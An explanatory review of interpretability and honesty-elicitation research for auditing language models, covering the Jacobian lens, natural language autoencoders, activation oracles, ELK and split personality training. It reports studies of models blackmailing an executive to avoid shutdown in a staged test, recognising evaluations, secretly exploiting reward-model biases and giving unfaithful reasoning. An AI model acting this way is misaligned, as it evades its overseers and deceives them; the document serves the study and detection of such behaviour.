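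Swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If swapping "spider" had changed the answer directly, because its direction overlapped with the one for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

In a second test, the researchers estimated a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the inside part fixed. This is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, and a linear probe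 alone cannot provide it.

A model can also use the same direction for several purposes, though less reliably than the best examples suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In the full study, 76 of 192 such swaps (40%) worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The swaps covered countries, months, animals and numbers, and worked best for countries and worst for number words.

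Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space as it processed a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to almost nothing, while multiple-choice answers and judgements of sentiment barely changed.

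For an auditor, this means information can shape an answer without showing up in the lens. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout unless someone asked how long a line was.

### What the lens cannot show

Each direction corresponds to one token, so the lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words. The readout is also an unstructured list. If it contained "applicant", "conviction" and "none", the regulator could not tell whether the model represented the applicant as having no conviction or was just processing a form with those words on it.

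In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them. They recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in its readouts, since a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour as automatically as it continues a Spanish text.

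The word "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised parts of the brain at once. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains comments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers on how far the comparison with language models holds. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels but point out that the brain keeps information active through feedback loops, which a language model lacks within a single pass through its layers. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors add that nobody has shown that the model contains the separate modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. They remain highly uncertain whether such models have experiences, but the lens can be useful to an auditor either way.

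The third commentary, by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, includes an independent test on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Experiments with translation and typing errors worked. Swapping the item the model reported thinking of had a weak effect in the expected direction. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

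On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This raises the objection about overlapping directions again. Changing "France" may change "Paris" because both directions contain something like "Frenchness", even if the model doesn't reason in two steps. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to separate the two explanations. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence that the lens reveals steps of factual reasoning comes mainly from experiments on Claude.

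Results from Qwen also suggest what a lens limited to single tokens can miss. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the lens listed phrases such as "what does this mean" at ambiguous sentences, including lines of poetry that at first looked like prose. Steering away from these phrases made the model worse at recognising puns and rhymes, though only on a few prompts that Nanda's team had picked by hand. An English vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so the lens would probably miss the state it describes.

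Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. One of Anthropic's examples is a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". Claude never blackmailed the executive in the normal runs, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for words like these. The researchers suggest that Claude may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda finds the words persuasive but the intervention less so, because removing those directions could also stop Claude from writing that the scenario looks like a test, and what it writes affects what it does next.

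### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in whole paragraphs instead of a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.

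Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers score the reconstruction instead. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

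$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. During training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time.

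The two copies initially produce nonsense, so the researchers begin by training them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to read a piece of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore get their style, and perhaps some of their content, from one model's guesses about how models think. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

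The introductory example is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation already mentioned a rabbit as the likely rhyme. To check this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. In one run, the couplet ended with "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". Steering worked about half the time. The original description also included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

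### Signs of test awareness

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass its safety evaluations but might still misbehave in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability. In real claude.ai conversations, from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training, the figure was under 1%.

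These percentages depend on a generous counting rule. The researchers generated a description for each of 50 random tokens per response, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. If flags occurred independently, flagging 0.6% of descriptions would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The researchers applied the same counting rule to real conversations, so the rule alone does not explain the difference. But most people on claude.ai are not solving programming problems, so a closer comparison is 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The grader flagged two of these (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The gap between 4% and 26% is still large, but the sample is small.

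The meaning of the flags is less clear. One flagged description contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested. The verbaliser, which started as a copy of the same model, might also have recognised the format from the activation and supplied the name itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect a model's suspicion. Steering Claude towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations but, as the researchers emphasise, they do not mean that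 Claude thinks it is being tested 26% of the time. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than Claude had openly stated, because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage.

### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs have also done better than other tools at an auditing game, in which an auditor investigates a model with a known flaw. For this game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

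The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list odd habits. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. These included a sparse autoencoder, which found features for individual habits but not for the motive behind them.

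The auditor therefore still failed at least 85% of the time, and it had some advantages that a real auditor would lack. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

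### Activation oracles

A related method trains a copy of a model, called an activation oracle, to answer written questions about activations inserted into its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

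They then tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. One set had learned to help users guess a word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. On models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from any of these models.

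Oracles often guess, and they were not trained to express doubt. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible reply regardless of what the activation contains. An NLA receives no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%.

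### Whose knowledge a description contains

When a language model is used to describe activations, its description may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) investigates this problem. The study first appeared in 2025, before NLAs and the Jacobian lens, and tests two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions, much like an activation oracle.

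Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbaliser receives activations from a text that mentions the country and has to name the currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the text and no activations. Averaged over six types of question, accuracy was:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
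| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has read anything more than the name of the country. A model can also be trained to recover the original text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most question types.

To test facts that only the target model could know, the researchers next trained it on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbaliser about each person's country, favourite food and so on. In one version, the attributes matched what someone might guess from the name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented the attributes too, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts.

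The verbaliser had been filling gaps with its own associations. Li and colleagues gave it activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, and it scored higher against the original, stereotypical answers than against those the target model had learned. This would be a serious failure for a question about a private individual. If the verbaliser recovered little more than the applicant's name from the activations, it might describe its own associations with such names, and the regulator would mistake these for information about him from the model under investigation.

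A verbaliser can also report information that the activations don't contain. Li and colleagues taught a verbaliser, LIT, about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never encountered them. An accurate description of that model would not have included a favourite food, but LIT named the correct one 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten possible foods.

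Their results leave open whether activations can reveal what a target knows. Even simple probes recovered only 18% to 38% of the invented attributes in a related test, so the facts may have been hard to find in those activations by any method. Karvonen and colleagues later built their own version of the test with shuffled attributes. Their oracles had never learned about the people either, but they answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for models with public weights, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some of the target's own knowledge, but they also gave many wrong answers.

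The Jacobian lens largely avoids this problem because it only multiplies the activation by a fixed table and has no store of facts to draw on. NLAs still have the problem. In the auditing game, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents about reward models. This is acceptable if the auditor wants to know what the model has learned, since the copy learned it too, but it is a weakness if she wants to know whether that knowledge was active when the model wrote a particular answer.

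### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Training an NLA protects only weakly against invented details, even though a false description should give a poor reconstruction. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and the missing part could include the detail that matters. A description can also contain an error that lowers the score only slightly. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. The source was on the right topic, so naming it probably moved the reconstruction in roughly the right direction.

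Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Reconstruction improved during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so better reconstruction apparently did not make the descriptions more truthful about the text.

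The two copies could develop a private code, in which words carry information to the reconstructor but mislead a human reader. Some early runs without the initial summaries drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but the descriptions could still be false.

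All these checks test the verbaliser's claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Its claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way, and there is no reason to assume that they contain fewer fabrications.

### Corroborating a description

Anthropic's researchers treat a description as a source of hypotheses. They trust its broad themes more than its details, and they give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which were more often true in their tests. Recurrence is still limited evidence, because the same verbaliser produces every description and can repeat a mistake.

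A more demanding check, which follows from the work of Li and colleagues, is to give a copy of the model the transcript but no activations and ask it for the same kind of description. If the claim appears in that description too, the researcher has no evidence that it came from the activation. She can also test the verbaliser on a model that has learned something different, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and see whether the description changes to match.

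In one intervention experiment, hidden instructions told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit changed the meaning of the instruction without naming an answer, so this is stronger evidence than the couplet about the mouse. But Claude's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

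The most convincing support for the descriptions comes from evidence outside the activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they found such data. In another case, Claude reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features pointed to the same explanation, although those features also have weaknesses.

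Suppose an NLA applied to the false statement about the job applicant produced the words "no criminal record". The regulator would first have to rule out the prompt, the verbaliser's associations and the general topic as sources of the phrase. Then she would have to show that changing the corresponding part of the activation changed the answer, and look for training data from which the model could have learned about him. Every step except the first requires the weights or the training data. Anthropic has released its code and several trained NLAs for open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models, but with a closed model she could only question the model itself unless the developer cooperated.

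## Asking the model, and training it to report honestly

The regulator could also ask the model directly whether the applicant has a conviction. Suppose it now answers that he has none. It may have represented his clean record all along, or her question may have hinted that something was wrong, and the model gave the answer she seemed to want. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters can only reward what looks right to them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the probable reason AI assistants tend to agree with their users' misconceptions. Asking settles the matter only if training has made the model report what it believes.

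### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, usually shortened to ELK. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos they like. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they might approve a plan that lets a thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond while the video still looks fine. But the predictor could hardly have got that video right without representing the tampering in some way, so it makes sense to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

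To get an answer, developers would train another part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and replies in words. They can only train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters do equally well on those cases: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into words, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would reach.

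| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people label only the cases they understand, both reporters get the same score. If the labellers are sometimes fooled, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

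Christiano and Xu's group looked for ways to rule out the human simulator, and then for cases where each would fail. A person who planned the tampering could label the video, since he knows what he did. But a reporter could then imitate a more thorough observer, who would catch any tampering a person could plan but miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them could be even more complicated. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a bad reporter could pass by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

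Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any counterexample, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people. Their report therefore doesn't show that the simpler methods would fail in practice. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem mathematically, starting with the difference between truth and honesty. Suppose someone asks a model about a quantity $Y$, and it answers $y$. The answer is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if $y$ is the value the model itself considers most likely, given what it has observed, $o$:

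$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

The subscript $A$ marks the model's own probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats this, he is honest but not truthful. By the same definition, a model that gave the applicant a 60% chance of having a conviction would be honest if it said he had one. The definition covers only the model's best guess, so an honest model need not reveal how unsure it is.

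For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a good way to train honesty when the evaluator knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues consider a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. People then use it on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The model may have learned to say whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

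Suppose, as a made-up example, that the engineer labels 100 programs. If all the labels are right, a perfect honest model and a perfect evaluation simulator both score 100. If the engineer misses the same kind of bug in five programs, the simulator still scores 100, but the honest model scores 95. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

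Their main theorem covers perfect feedback. The proof compares a model that aims to give true answers with one that aims to match the evaluator's answers. Both give the same answers in training, where the evaluator is always right. On some input outside the training data, the evaluator would be wrong and the two models would answer differently. The second model is still optimal in training, so a training method that could return any model that is optimal in training could return the second one.

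The theorem depends heavily on the condition in the last sentence. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could return either. In their abstract, they leave this condition out and state that no strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". Real training may well not be indifferent, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and reporting a belief might be simpler than modelling an evaluator, though the vault example suggests it might not be. The theorem gives no probabilities. It would still hold if 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced an honest model, but the developers could not tell from the training scores whether they had the exception.

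The theorem also assumes that the model and its questioner describe the world with the same variables. A model's picture of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to "conviction", and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside. Removing the assumption would make ELK harder, so developers cannot escape the theorem's conclusion by rejecting it.

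The theorem does not rule out training that uses activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Developers could reward a model when its answer agrees with a probe that reads its beliefs. But the probe would need to be trustworthy, and if people label its training data, it could learn to detect what people judge true, for the same reason that a model could. The model might also learn to fool the probe. Developers could also look for a kind of training that favours honest models for other reasons, such as their simplicity.

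Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and $s$ points for accepting it, with $s$ ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. A label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, stricter than any in the training data. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the label, although three of the nine runs failed to improve. This is a weak test of ELK because rejecting a wrong sum already earned more whenever $s$ was below 1, and the researchers could only set up that reward because they knew the right answers.

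### Models with planted errors

Mallen and colleagues built models whose hidden knowledge they already knew. They trained eight language models on each of twelve kinds of question, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error if it contains the name Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so for 12 + 25 it rejects 37 and accepts 47.

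The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. This imitates the situation in ELK, where people can only label easy cases and the model may not be truthful on the others. They report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

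The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best method 0.79, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those in the training data, the best method recovered 89%.

The probes faced the same ambiguity as the models in the theorem. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. When the researchers switched to Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer. Even so, results varied a lot by subject,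 with the best method recovering 88% of the gap in multiplication but only 40% on science questions.

They also built a detector that learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It picked out Bob's prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But on three sets of questions where the models behaved much the same for both names, a detector built on the best probe still scored 0.75 to 0.90. It was probably responding in part to the name rather than the untruthfulness.

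Probes may recover the correct answer more easily when a model's errors were planted than when they arose naturally. Mallen and colleagues usually trained only a small set of added weights, which could leave the model's original representation of the truth in place. When they retrained all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with added weights. A model that learned a falsehood from its original training data might have no correct answer for a probe to find.

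Sometimes a good question is enough to reveal what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model, like those used to test activation oracles, to hide a secret word. They could recover the word both with methods that read the model's activations and with methods that used only its output.

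### A second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a model to review its own answers. They add a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave it off while the model answers a user. Then they turn it on, insert a marker, and have the model, now acting as an "honest persona", write a review that ends in a pass or a fail. Because the adapter is off while the model answers, training it can't affect the answers users see.

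The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases and deny doing so, much like the Claude model in the auditing game described earlier. For example, it might add a country's population in brackets because it had learned that the program scoring its answers gave higher scores for this. Half of the answers reviewed showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
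|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model, asked directly | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues' headline comparison is 96% accuracy against nearly 0%, but the 96% is an average over biased and clean answers, and the altered model scores 50% on that same measure. An ordinary Llama model given no information about the biases caught nearly half of them, although the paper describes them as invisible from outside. The persona still did much better than the ordinary model and often named the exact bias in its reviews.

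It is less clear that the persona was reporting what had happened inside the model as it answered. Its weights already contained the invented biases, so it could have read the answer and recognised a familiar bias in it. The most accurate version reread the whole conversation with the adapter switched on, which changes the activations. Versions that kept the original activations averaged only 85% to 87%. The persona could also list many of the biases without a conversation to review. These results are good evidence that the method brings out knowledge a model has learned to deny, which may be all an auditor needs, but weaker evidence that it explains a particular answer.

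Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from surface cues in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the instructions that had produced the answers, so that a reviewer that relied on them would make mistakes. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a persona trained on Gemma's answers and reviewing them, and by 4.5 points for one trained on a Qwen model's answers and reviewing those. Self-knowledge couldn't help Gemma review Qwen's answers, so the researchers attribute 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge. This is a rough division of one drop in accuracy, and it doesn't mean that half of the 96% comes from self-knowledge.

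The persona also outperformed linear probes on a Qwen model, by 93.9% to 88.2% on kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on and by 90.6% to 81.0% on others. However, it was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it was trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If the model invented the applicant's conviction in this way, even a perfectly honest persona would have no known falsehood to report.

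### Whether models can observe their own states

Other researchers have asked whether models can report their internal states without special training. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their processing, and in some trials he added the direction for a concept to their activations. The models sometimes detected and named the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model described the direction for text in capital letters as an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

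A model could pass this test by noticing that something was odd, without knowing that the oddity was inside it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also reported an injected thought in many of the trials where only the text had changed. When asked to choose between changed text, changed activations and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Gemma mostly chose "neither" and could not tell the two kinds of change apart.

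They found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the models did. In another test, they trained the probe that produced the labels on randomly shuffled data, so that the labels could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

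Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and their results changed with the wording of the prompts. They also argue more generally that introspection requires a separate process that monitors the one doing the task. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, behaviour alone can't establish that a monitoring process exists.

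In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to address the first objection. They kept the text identical, injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens or nowhere, and asked the model which token they had changed. Three models identified the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Neither injecting random directions of the same size nor writing the concept's word in the text produced this result. They also found small groups of attention heads (the units of a layer's attention part) that affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads that helped determine which token it named.

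So these models can use information about an internal change even when that information isn't in the text. But Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models were good at locating, and Llama reported a change in 37% of trials where there was none. The task also didn't require the models to tell an internal change from a strange prompt, which Singh's group had seen them fail to do. The remaining disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection, because Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on that change.

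A model may not report a state even when that state affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments with an injected state representing pain. The state changed what the model did, a probe could detect it where the answer formed, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet when the model was asked about the state, injecting it produced no more reports than control injections did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Training could lead a model to report such states, but *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) cites evidence that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state.

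Comparisons between models have also given mixed results. In a study by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same information. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that a model's judgements matched its own token probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

### Reasons written before the answer

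Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a regulator might treat this text as a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether the record is accurate by planting a hint, such as adding "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure below 20% for reasoning models, apparently from the same research, so the rate probably depends on which hints are counted. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

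Models also make mistakes in their written steps and then give the right answer without mentioning a correction. Following those steps exactly would give a different answer, so some of the computation must have happened elsewhere. In other cases, a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative" reasoning.

Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A hint removes that need, so experiments with hints probably show reasoning near its least faithful. When a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass through the layers, the written steps have to carry intermediate results forward. Researchers can check whether the model relies on the steps by inserting an error into them and seeing whether the answer changes. But text can be useful to the model without meaning what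 it appears to mean. For example, repeating "Let me think." improved Gemini's recall of facts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) therefore compares the written steps with the words that the Jacobian lens finds in the activations, which requires access to the model's weights.

A model can state that a man has a criminal conviction without working anything out, so the reasons it writes down are much weaker evidence of what produced the statement than the steps of a long calculation would be of what produced its answer.

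## What it would mean for a model to know something

Asking a model to report what it knows makes sense only if it knows something. For their experiment, Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is easy to measure but far from what philosophers usually mean by the word. When asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma would usually answer "BMW", although the probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones. Depending on what we mean by knowledge, Gemma could know the right answer and fail to give it, falsely believe that BMW makes the bus, or have no beliefs at all.

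### Justified true belief

Philosophers since Plato have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. A person knows that Volvo makes the B58 if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that someone can meet all three conditions by luck and still not know. Many philosophers now add a fourth condition, but they generally still require truth and belief.

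Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that chatbots meet any of the three conditions for knowledge. Their statements are often false and have no clear justification, either from reasons or from a direct causal link to the facts. He also finds it hard to see how a model could believe anything, because he takes belief to be a mental act of committing to a claim despite uncertainty.

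Gemma's answer that Volvo makes the B58 is true. Whether it is justified depends on how strict the standard is. Gemma cannot inspect a bus, and any reasons it generates may not be the ones behind its answer. But some philosophers require only a reliable connection between a belief and the facts. Broersen himself points out that models would produce different outputs if the facts were different, because people would have written different texts. If Gemma learned about the B58 from accurate texts, it might meet this weaker standard.

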